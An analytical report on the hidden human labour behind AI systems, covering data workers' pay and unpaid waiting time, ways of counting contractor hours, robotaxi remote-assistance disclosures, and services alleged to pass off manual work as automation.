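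Each task usually has an "average estimated time". Of the 69 per cent of surveyed workers who had to meet one, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if it lasted three hours. If he spent ten minutes on it, he said, he was paid for only five. The pay record would then show half the time he had worked.

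Companies then check the work. Telus rates its workers weekly with quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97 per cent accuracy. An automated system may suspend workers who miss their targets. At Outlier, a reviewer without business expertise marked down an answer from a worker who had it, and the worker had to appeal. If the reviewer is a person, their time is hidden labour too. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom*, reports that the data workers interviewed so far in China and Australia often can't tell which company their work is for, or whether a human or an AI agent assesses it.

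In the US survey, 66 per cent of workers said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent said more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker reported 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. A worker with those hours and pay who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.75 an hour over 37 hours, and the employer's records would omit more than a fifth of that time. Waiting adds nothing to the output, so an auditor should list it separately, but a client who wants ratings within the hour relies on people being there when tasks arrive.

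The survey also found cleanup work. Tahlia Kirk writes technical material on Google projects for the consulting company Accenture. Since her team started using AI tools, she said, its writers seem to spend a quarter of their day on the client's complaints about errors. They search old versions of the text to prove that the client's own tool introduced the mistakes, and they also have to correct the tool's errors before the client sees them. If her estimate is right, the tool's apparent quality is partly the writers' work. She also said managers were cutting the style rules from 400 to about 200, while the tool could not check all 400. Some of the work the tool seems to save may therefore have ended because the standard dropped, and a relocation ratio for her team would compare two different products.

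The report's percentages are rough. It puts the share of workers who are independent contractors at 23 per cent in one passage and 19 per cent in another. It also reports that employers regularly assign 87 per cent of workers tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but its breakdown adds up to only 83 per cent. These gaps are too small to change the overall findings.

### Inquiries that workers run

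An outside researcher may not know what to ask. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that let data workers decide what to ask. Between 2023 and 2025 it hired 25 of them from ten countries, including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, and paid them €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours' work.

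The organisers interviewed candidates, discussed the risks with them, trained them in research methods and gave each an adviser. Each worker or small group then picked a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues and decided how to present the results. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, short magazines and written reports. Local lawyers reviewed each one before publication.

Three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram content for Telus in Germany interviewed colleagues for a podcast, using a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880 and that they had rewritten to fit their own jobs. Unlike an outside academic, they already knew the job and the people who did it. Another worker, a woman who had moderated content in Nairobi, investigated violence against migrant women at the company, which colleagues might not have described to a stranger.

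*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) combines questionnaires and desk research with data that workers obtained by using their legal right to it. When a company hands over its log of a worker's tasks and hours, a researcher can compare it with what the worker remembers. This is useful because workers may misjudge how long a short task took.

### The expert tier

For years the typical data worker was paid a few cents to label a picture. By 2025 and 2026, AI developers were also hiring professionals. The Turkish news outlet bianet reported in 2026 that platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and Micro1 recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Infobae reported that Outlier also advertises for doctors.

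These workers write difficult prompts, judge the model's reasoning and grade its answers. A lawyer, for instance, might write a question about a contract, list what a good answer must contain and grade the model's attempt. Much like Gill's job, the work comes with instructions, a time limit and a check, but these workers may now write the tasks as well as do them.

The main reason for the change is that models have improved. As they get better at mathematics, chemistry or less common languages, developers need people who know enough to spot the remaining errors, according to Dawn. In October 2025, Outlier was offering experts in fields such as biology $30 to $50 an hour. Yang reports that people with doctorates or equivalent qualifications, typically in richer countries, can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, although such tasks are rare. Most of the ten people in Yang's continuing study did general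 work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally earned A$6 a day or less. All ten said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the tasks left were harder and slower. So lower-paid general work still exists but may be shrinking.

Some of this work may be relocated labour in a new form. One analyst for Mercor in California told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about training a model to make a recruiter's hiring decisions. If an employer replaces its recruiters with the model, part of their judgement will have moved to the analyst, who supplied it in advance. But the analyst's work may be very small per hiring decision if the model makes many of them.

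Workers' accounts suggest that experts can be easier to replace than their pay implies. A communications specialist, whom bianet calls Victoria, was working about 20 hours a week for a leading AI laboratory when the client cut the time allowed for each task and the number of workers on the project tripled. In her last two weeks she found only three hours of work. Another worker, Deniz, had spent two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex when he and the rest of his team of 30 learned by email that it was over. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were recruited as an expert but ended up doing the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. As when Remotasks left Kenya, the buyers evidently thought they could manage without particular workers, though not necessarily without experts altogether.

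### Who takes part, and what they can say

How researchers recruit workers affects whose testimony they collect. Rahman and Sultana recruited partly through training centres, where they were more likely to meet people entering or staying in the trade than those who had given up. The American survey began with union members and spread through social media and workers' networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Miceli and colleagues accepted only workers already involved in organising, partly because such people had the contacts and experience to handle the risks.

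Separate publications may rely on the same people. Dawn quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms. She appears to be the same person as Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who made an animated film for the project run by Miceli and colleagues. This doesn't make her account less credible, but a reader who came across both could easily count her as two witnesses.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that a research team in Europe published a short questionnaire as a paid task on the platforms themselves, and more than 5,000 people completed it. Recruiting this way reaches people who have never heard of a union, but it misses the employees of outsourcing companies, who don't pick up tasks on a platform.

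How much this bias matters depends on the claim. Gill's description of rating two sets of search results shows that somebody does that job, however he came to answer the survey. But the share of data workers who worry about money, reported as 86 per cent, could be quite different in another sample. Fieldwork is therefore better evidence of what the work consists of than of how common any feature of it is.

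Confidentiality agreements limit what researchers can publish and what readers can check. Most workers in the American survey are anonymous, and so are Victoria and Deniz. The German moderators had signed strict agreements but decided to name Telus and Meta. To protect themselves, they used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted, and recorded in German because their accents in English might have identified them. Fuentes Anaya and her colleagues chose not to name their platforms or clients, which was safer for them but means an auditor cannot connect their work with a particular product.

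Confidentiality agreements can still be useful evidence. An auditor who can read an organisation's contracts can look for clauses that forbid suppliers or freelancers to mention their work, and ask what the work was. Such a clause doesn't prove that the organisation is hiding human labour, because companies also use these clauses to protect unreleased products and customers' data.

### Hours per request, and what would fail

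To turn testimony into hours per unit of output, an auditor needs the number of workers, their hours and the amount of output those hours served. Surveys supply only the hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think that the companies behind the main AI models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers, but say there isn't enough public data to determine the exact number. Suppose there were 20,000, each working 29 hours a week. Their work would come to about two seconds a request if it supported a billion requests a week and about 21 seconds if it supported a hundred million, but the workers would give the same survey answers in both cases.

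Testimony is even weaker evidence of whether a system would fail without these people. Workers often say that it would, and some have good reasons. One GlobalLogic worker wished the public knew "how much slack we as AI workers are pulling" to spare the companies embarrassment. But although workers see the errors they correct, they seldom see what happens to the product when they stop. Deniz knew that 30 people had lost their work when his project closed, but only Yandex could have known whether its system got worse.

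Google came close to running a withdrawal test in late 2024. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it had encouraged the people who rate its Gemini model to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, and then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Comparing Gemini's specialised answers before and after the change would have given some idea of how much it depended on qualified raters, but the raters had no way to do this.

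Xu and Hauser were better placed, because they watched the people and the machine together. The robot, Dra, wore a harness attached to the ceiling, which kept it from falling when the engineers had to stop its motors in an emergency. They could see that it needed somebody to open the noodles. To learn as much about an insurer's model, a fieldworker would have to be in the room where contractors check its decisions, including on a day when the contractors are absent.

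## Payrolls, contractor spending and supply-chain records

Workers can say how long a task took, but they seldom know how many other people were doing it or what the client paid. Financial records contain some of this information. When an organisation moves a job to a contractor, its payroll falls and its spending on services rises. With fewer employees and the same output, its output per employee rises even though people are doing as much work as before.

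Suppose an insurer's 100 claims staff settle 100,000 claims a year, or 1,000 each. The insurer transfers 20 of them to an agency, which assigns them back to the same jobs. The insurer now has 80 claims employees and settles 1,250 claims per employee, so productivity appears to have risen by 25 per cent, although the same 100 people are doing the same work.

American manufacturers did something like this on a large scale in the 1990s. Economists measured it carefully, and their method shows what an auditor would need to measure it at an AI company.

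### Putting agency workers back into the count

*Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2006) estimated how many staffing-agency workers American manufacturers used between 1989 and 2004. Official statistics counted them in the staffing industry, even if they spent every day on a car assembly line. Asking the workers was unreliable too, because about half of those on an agency's payroll named the client as their employer.

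The economists therefore combined two sources. A large survey of employers gave the number of agency workers in each of 18 occupations. A household survey, which the government ran five times between 1995 and 2005, asked temporary workers about the company where they had been sent. From this they calculated the share of each occupation that went to manufacturers, which was 85.5 per cent for production workers, 49.9 per cent for labourers and helpers, and 19.3 per cent for office staff. The estimate is then a sum over occupations:

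agency workers in manufacturing = sum of (agency workers in an occupation × share of that occupation sent to manufacturers)

If agencies had 1,000 workers in each of those three occupations, the method would add 1,547 people (855 + 499 + 193) to manufacturing. With the actual figures, it added 419,000 in 1989 and more than 1.4 million in 2000. Official manufacturing employment fell by 4.1 per cent between those years, but the total including agency workers rose by 1.4 per cent.

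The effect on productivity follows from the same numbers:

official output per worker = corrected output per worker × (1 + agency workers ÷ employees)

Agency workers added 2.3 per cent to the manufacturers' own workforce in 1989 and about 8 per cent in 2000. The factor in brackets therefore grew from about 1.02 to 1.08, or half a percentage point a year. Dey and colleagues reached the same figure and calculated that it made up about 14 per cent of the growth in output per worker. Meyer's blog post *Productivity and Offshoring... Again* quotes a similar calculation by Houseman that lowers annual growth in the 1990s from 3.71 to 3.17 per cent. Over ten years, those rates produce rises of 44 and 37 per cent.

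The method assumes that the share of each occupation going to manufacturers stayed constant, and statistical tests broadly supported this. Agency workers worked about 8 per cent fewer hours a week than comparable employees, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

Agency work distorts measured productivity growth only when its use changes, and the distortion can go either way. In the downturn of 2000 to 2001, manufacturers cut agency workers disproportionately. Those cuts did not show up in their own employment, so official figures understated productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points. The later journal version, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2012), put agency workers at 9.2 per cent of direct employment in 2006. An update to 2015, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka), found the same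 pattern of understatement in the recession and overstatement in the recovery.

Most of the official productivity growth remained after the correction, as did the steep fall in manufacturing employment after 2000. This gives some reason to doubt that relocated labour will explain away most of the gains from AI, although manufacturers had less opportunity than AI institutions to hide workers, who stood on the manufacturers' own factory floors.

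Houseman (2006) points out in *Outsourcing, Offshoring, and Productivity Measurement in U.S. Manufacturing* that when a company replaces its own workers with cheaper ones elsewhere, the saving shows up in the statistics as a productivity gain, even in measures designed to include purchased services. An insurer that replaced a $30-an-hour clerk with a $10-an-hour reviewer abroad would seem more productive even if the reviewer took just as long to do the same work.

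Spending records can also mislead when they do not identify the buyer. The American government's tables of trade between industries assigned manufacturers about 15 per cent of the staffing industry's output in 1992 and 5 per cent in 1997, but Dey and colleagues estimated that 29 per cent of agency workers were in manufacturing in 1992 and 36 per cent in 1997. Atencio De Leon (2023) had better records, because since 2006 official surveys have asked individual plants what they spend on temporary and leased staff. This made it possible to convert each plant's spending into a number of workers.

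### The same correction for an AI supplier

Mercor, a platform that hires professionals to train models, is an extreme case. In July 2026 it had about 400 full-time staff and annualised revenue of $2 billion, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. That is about $5 million per full-time employee. It was also paying contractors more than $4 million a day, a rate of more than $1.46 billion a year.

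An auditor needs an hourly rate to convert that sum into workers. At $100 an hour, it buys 14.6 million hours, the work of about 8,100 full-time people at 1,800 hours a year. At $50 an hour, it buys twice as many hours. Adding these workers to the 400 staff reduces revenue per worker from $5 million to about $235,000 at the higher rate and $120,000 at the lower one.

Counting contractors by head would give a different answer. AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive* reported that Mercor managed over 30,000 contractors while paying them more than $2 million a day in total. That is about $70 each per day, so many of them probably worked only an hour or two a day, or not every day.

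The contractors' hours also belong in the accounts of Mercor's clients. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91 per cent of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. On those figures, the developers paid for about $370 million of contractors' time in six months. At $50 to $100 an hour, that is equivalent to 4,100 to 8,300 full-time workers who were not on any developer's payroll, and Mercor is only one supplier.

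This calculation depends most on the hourly rate. *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* (Rani and Dhir) reports that crowdworkers in developing countries earn a median of about $2 an hour. At that rate, the same $370 million would buy the work of more than 200,000 people. The rate is too low for lawyers and doctors, but an auditor who had only an invoice total would not know which rate to use.

Suppliers' revenue is rising fast. In November 2026 Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $250 million in sales for the latest month, equivalent to $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reported in 2026 that the rival platform Handshake had passed an annualised $1 billion and that micro1 had gone from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. These annual figures multiply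 a recent month by twelve, so they are well above what the companies have billed. Mercor was quoting $2 billion a year in the summer, when its actual revenue for half a year was $614 million.

### Thirty suppliers and an unknown number of workers

An auditor also has to know who buys from whom. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch research centre that investigates multinational companies, lists suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, using media reports, union statements and company publications. The five companies use at least 30 data-work firms between them. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva thinks the list is probably incomplete because it includes only publicly disclosed relationships.

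Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. An auditor who relied on the suppliers' addresses would therefore record many of the workers on the wrong continent.

Silva also found that suppliers depend on the large technology companies much more than those companies depend on them. A single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, while the technology companies spread their orders over several suppliers and can drop any of them. The suppliers are in the same position as the labellers in the earlier insurance example.

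The cost of human labour can appear in a cloud-computing bill. Amazon Augmented AI, launched in 2020, lets cloud customers add human review to their machine-learning systems. Amazon advertises a workforce of over 500,000 independent contractors for it, available around the clock through Mechanical Turk. Google and Microsoft also give cloud customers access to data-work suppliers. An insurer that bought human review this way might reasonably record the cost as computing, so a search of its labour spending could miss it.

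Nobody has a good count of the workers. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, refers to "millions" worldwide. TPI's Italian article *Dietro le quinte dell'intelligenza artificiale* gives nearly 20 million, with no clear source. American unions and campaigners thought that the main AI models relied on tens of thousands. These figures cover different groups, and some probably include everyone who has ever registered on a platform.

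Market estimates offer a rough check on the figure of 20 million workers. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) cites an estimate of $3.77 billion for 2024, rising to $17.10 billion by 2030. If the workers had shared the whole 2024 sum, with nothing left for the suppliers, each would have received about $190, or some 94 hours' pay at $2 an hour. So either most of the 20 million work very little, or a great deal of data work falls outside the estimate. The estimate is also shaky, since Tech Policy Press quotes another firm's figure of $1.2 billion for the same year, less than a third as much.

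### Spreading training labour over a model's life

Some of the hours in a supplier's invoice go into a model before anybody uses it. The earlier formula for the relocation ratio divides this preparation time by the number of cases, which depends on how long the model stays in use:

number of cases = cases per month × months in use

Suppose the claims office handles 10,000 claims a month, and contractors spent 5,000 hours labelling and testing before launch. Checks and corrections take three minutes a claim, and approvals used to take six.

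| Months before the office replaces the model | Preparation per claim (minutes) | All human time per claim (minutes) | Relocation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.58 |

People work more than twice as long as before if the model lasts three months, but save more than a quarter of their time if it lasts two years. The office breaks even at ten months, and at launch nobody knows whether the model will last that long. A vendor who assumes five years and a critic who assumes three months could reach opposite conclusions from the same invoices.

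For a popular general-purpose model, the lifetime hardly affects the total. Three million hours of preparation, spread over a billion requests a week, would come to about 0.8 seconds a request for a lifetime of three months and 0.1 seconds for two years. Both are tiny compared with almost any task the model might take over. The lifetime therefore matters most for specialised systems with few users, where an organisation is most likely to have removed a particular human step.

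Data can also be reused in later models. If half of the office's labels went into the next model too, half of the time spent on those labels would count towards the next model's claims. Dividing a year's purchases of data work by a year's output avoids having to assume how long data or models stay in use. This works when purchases are steady, but at present it would overstate the labour behind each request, because suppliers' sales are growing so quickly that much of what developers buy this year will serve next year's models.

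### What companies disclose and what the law will require

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing how many hours of data work they buy and from whom, but they mostly don't. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) cites a finding from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a comparison of what AI developers disclose, that large technology companies usually do not name their data-work suppliers. Silva adds that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which human annotation services they had used.

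Some companies may not disclose how many of these workers they have because they don't know. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (Rest of World, 2025), Casilli says that people he interviews at large companies sometimes don't know the number. A company that buys a finished dataset at a fixed price has no need to ask how many hours went into it. An auditor may then have to ask the supplier, whose contract may forbid it from answering.

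The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, will create some of the missing records. Platforms will have to tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people regularly work through them, on what contractual basis, and for what average hours and income. They will also have to name the intermediaries they deal with. The directive covers only work done inside the EU, so it would help an auditor count a freelancer in Lisbon who rates a chatbot's answers, but not one in Nairobi who does the same task for the same client. It also does not require platforms to say which AI system the work was for.

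The EU's AI Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to document how they obtained and labelled their training data and what human oversight the system needs. The systems will also have to log events automatically. Once these duties take effect, an auditor will be able to learn that people labelled the data and how they did it, but the Act does not require a provider to record how many people there were or how long they worked.

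Silva points to a third law, the EU's corporate due diligence directive, which requires large companies to look into abuses in their supply chains. Legislators have recently weakened it.

### Whether labelling is shrinking

Several of the largest job losses at data suppliers followed a change of supplier, so such losses do not necessarily mean that developers need fewer people. Google, which provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, ended its contract in 2024. Appen then cut costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 of its own employees, while Google told the Guardian that the work would go to "new suppliers". In 2025, Google and other clients left Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of it. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) describes more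 than 1,000 Kenyans losing their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. An auditor who saw only one supplier's accounts would record the end of the work, when much of it had probably moved to a competitor.

Changes in method are better evidence that some labelling is really ending. Micro1 sells synthetic data, or machine-generated examples, including video descriptions that no person wrote. Developers also use AI feedback, in which one model rates another's answers. Anthropic's early version, published in 2022, used a model to judge which answers were less harmful according to a short list of written principles, while people still rated helpfulness. Some researchers expect reinforcement-learning environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks. These are software simulations in which a model practises a job and learns from whether it succeeds. Mercor itself announced in July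 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a company that designs such environments.

Human time per example falls sharply in all of these but doesn't reach zero, because somebody still writes the principles or builds the simulated software, and decides what counts as success. Suppliers can also sell one dataset to several customers, as micro1 does, which spreads the same human hours over more models.

Some paid labellers have used AI to do their work without the buyer knowing. Dias found that Brazilians checking posts and advertisements for Meta, through Appen, earned about ten cents for each one and had to check 40 an hour. Under that pressure, workers often used ChatGPT to classify the posts. Meta's spending would still have looked like payment for human judgement.

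Casilli expects data work to last as long as people develop AI. Foody (2026) goes further in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claiming that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He sells that knowledge, so his prediction is weak evidence by itself, but the sales figures show that developers are paying for more of it.

A developer can spend more on data work and still buy fewer hours of it. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 5 million hours of simple labelling. If the developer switched to expert work at $100 an hour and raised its budget tenfold, to $100 million, it would buy only 1 million hours, 80 per cent fewer. It would also be paying far fewer people, so reports that general annotators are losing work and reports that expert platforms' revenue is booming could both be accurate.

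The workers' share of revenue may fall even on the expert platforms. According to The Information's figures, Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 56 per cent by 2030. That would leave at most 44 per cent for contractors, compared with about two-thirds now, so Mercor's revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same.

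## Official inquiries, court cases and leaks

Suppliers' sales figures show how much data work AI companies buy, but not who steps in once a system is running. Companies rarely volunteer that information, but some of it has come out because a senator wrote letters, prosecutors brought charges, a union challenged job cuts or a contractor talked to a journalist. Robotaxis are the best-documented case, because seven companies received the same questions in one inquiry.

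### Seven companies and an unanswered question

On 3 February 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to each of seven driverless-vehicle companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven use people at a distance to help when the vehicles' software can't determine what to do, and that all refused to say how often those people step in.

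Aurora, May Mobility and Tesla all declined to give the frequency. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's head of government relations wrote only that it "varies". May Mobility called its figures confidential and said they could mislead because companies measure differently. Tesla cited trade secrets and left the question out of its reply, along with those on delays, incidents and internal policies.

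Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now, but it did not give the total number of interactions. The total fell by almost nine-tenths if the number of other interactions stayed the same, but it did not fall at all if other interactions increased by as much as those about obstacles decreased.

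Waymo gave the most informative answer. The company keeps detailed figures on requests by city and time of day to schedule enough staff. It said that requests per mile had fallen over time and that the vehicle resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent replies. It withheld the figures because they would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. An auditor with access to the company would therefore know to ask for them.

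Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep quiet because the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are" (quoted by Futurism from Wired). Both her explanation and Waymo's could be true, since the same number would inform competitors as well as customers. But a company's refusal is poor evidence that its number is high, because all seven companies refused and they can't all be equally dependent on remote staff.

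| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can they drive the vehicle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | no figure given | no |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | no |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back | no |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | no |
| Tesla | Texas and California | no figure given | yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
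| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | no |
| Zoox | United States | at worst 333 | no |

Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had revealed this when Markey questioned him at a Senate hearing the day after the letters went out. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Staffing 70 posts around the clock takes almost 300 people working 40 hours a week, so the total workforce must be larger than the number on duty. Together, the number on duty and the fleet's mileage limit how much help each trip can be getting.

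Waymo described the 70 remote agents as a small portion of the staff behind its fleet, which also needs mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who get the cars ready for passengers. Some of those jobs existed at taxi companies too, but counting only the remote agents would miss most of the human labour behind robotaxis.

### What happens when nobody answers

Markey's report treats delay as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a threshold for remote assistance. Waymo replied that its figures cover only transmission, and that the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes seconds. A tenth of a second matters little when a stopped car needs to know whether a road is closed.

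A vehicle's dependence on remote staff shows more clearly in what it does when they don't answer. Aurora's trucks would pull off the road. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop, and the company can send somebody out to them. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of robotaxis available if they can't keep up. Markey's office concluded from such arrangements that the vehicles rely on people, while the companies concluded that the vehicles' safety does not. Both are right, because a car that has parked itself is safe but isn't completing its trip. Zoox's practice is the plainest evidence of human dependency in the seven letters, since it ties the amount of service to the number of remote staff working.

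### Advice and driving

*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) objects to any suggestion that Waymo's staff drive its cars. Agents do not watch particular vehicles. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a request to an agent, and its software accepts or rejects the advice it receives. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo says nobody has done this outside training.

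Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car when everything else has failed. Tesla explained that this avoids waiting for an employee or the emergency services to come and move it. Counting remote takeovers would therefore make Tesla look more dependent on people than a competitor that sends someone out in a van, even though the van trip probably takes longer.

The distinction between advising and driving matters for safety and the law because it determines who is responsible for the car's movements, but it is much less useful for judging whether labour has been relocated. Waymo's agents check whether a car is clean or still has somebody in it, and suggest ways around obstacles. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and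 later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A taxi driver would have done all of this, so it is relocated labour in the strict sense even though nobody in Michigan steered the car, but it is far less labour than a driver's whole shift.

After the hearing, three people told the transport writer Andrew Miller (2026) that they felt Waymo had been caught out. He objected to the idea that the company had admitted something shameful. Waymo and Zoox had both published explanations of remote assistance in 2024. In a letter asking the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, Markey acknowledged that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard (Markey, 2026). His inquiry revealed how many agents Waymo has on duty, where they work, and that Tesla's agents can drive its cars.

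The certification company TÜV SÜD had already audited Waymo's agents in 2025. It spent several days at one of the centres, watched training and daily operations, and confirmed that the agents' work met an industry code's definition of assistance rather than driving. Waymo says the audit covered safety, training and cybersecurity. An auditor looking for hidden labour would also have wanted the request log.

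### One wrong answer

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a rare view of a single exchange between a driverless car and a remote worker. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars went past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt, and the findings are preliminary.

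Markey's office cited the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and the incident does weaken that assurance. The office also wondered whether the agent had an American driving licence. Lacking one seems a less likely explanation, since Waymo's licensing exception applies to its overseas staff and this agent was in Michigan.

The car had acted correctly until the human agent's wrong answer reversed its decision, so a person in the loop does not always make up for a weak machine. The exchange would score below zero on the Human Reliance Index, but in a log of human-in-the-loop events the wrong answer would look the same as a correct one. The cars also made mistakes on their own. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least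 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its vehicles in December to update their software.

### The monitor in the following car

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising from the front of each car. On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that some rides had no safety monitor in the car, and Tesla's shares rose by about 4 per cent. That day, Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) described a video in which black Teslas closely followed two of the driverless cars. Electrek concluded that the monitors had moved into the cars behind.

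If so, Musk's statement was accurate, but the change saved no labour. Each hour of supervision inside the robotaxi was replaced by at least an hour of supervision from a second car following it. If the chase car carried a driver and a separate monitor, the relocation ratio would be 2, even though a count of "monitors in the car" would have fallen to zero.

The evidence is thinner than the coverage suggests. The Drive (2026) repeated the story but relied on Electrek and the same video, which showed only two robotaxis. Electrek inferred that the people in the following cars were monitors, without speaking to any of them. Only "a few" vehicles were running without a monitor, according to a post by Tesla's head of AI quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

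Six days later Musk told investors on an earnings call that, as of "maybe yesterday or so", there was no chase car either, according to a transcript from Tesla. Electrek replied that people looking for the driverless cars could no longer find any. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how many unsupervised rides had taken place. The chase cars may have been a brief stage in testing, as even Electrek allowed. The supervision work may since have ended, moved to the remote centres in Austin and Palo Alto, or gone back inside the cars. Counting the people supervising each ride at every location would have shown which.

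### Paying somebody to close the door

A Waymo car can't leave if a passenger has left a door open. In early 2026 a DoorDash courier in Atlanta posted on Reddit a job offer to drive to a Waymo car and close its door. The job paid $6.25, plus $5 once the courier had verified completion, according to Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors*. Fortune (2026) put the top payment at $24. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed they were running a pilot programme in a joint statement to 404 Media (*Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*), and called open doors a rare event.

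Without that courier's post, an outsider would have had trouble finding the work. It doesn't appear in Waymo's payroll or its remote-assistance figures, and it may look like an ordinary delivery in DoorDash's accounts. A taxi driver would have leaned over and shut the door, a task too small for anyone to list among the job's duties. Sending a courier takes far longer, so the human time spent on this one task went up.

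Engineers can remove this kind of leftover task. Euronews (2026) reported that future Waymo vehicles will probably have automated doors. Gray and Suri's account of automation's last mile predicts this change, but it also predicts that the next vehicle will need human help with another task.

### Services accused of posing as automatic

Remote assistants help a machine that does most of the driving. In a few other cases, officials or journalists have alleged that people did most of the work.

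The shopping app Nate promised to buy goods from any online shop with one tap, using AI to fill in the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million from investors while the app completed effectively none of its purchases automatically and workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. If this is true, Nate is a pure case of what Tubaro and colleagues call impersonation. It is also the counterpart of the motor factory's soldering robot, because there had never been a machine to take over the human work.

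Presto sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that workers outside the restaurants, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70 per cent of orders. Presto had advertised that the system needed no human intervention in over 95 per cent of cases, and later changed this to no intervention by *restaurant staff*. The new wording kept the same percentage but left out help from workers elsewhere. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors, but imposed no fine.

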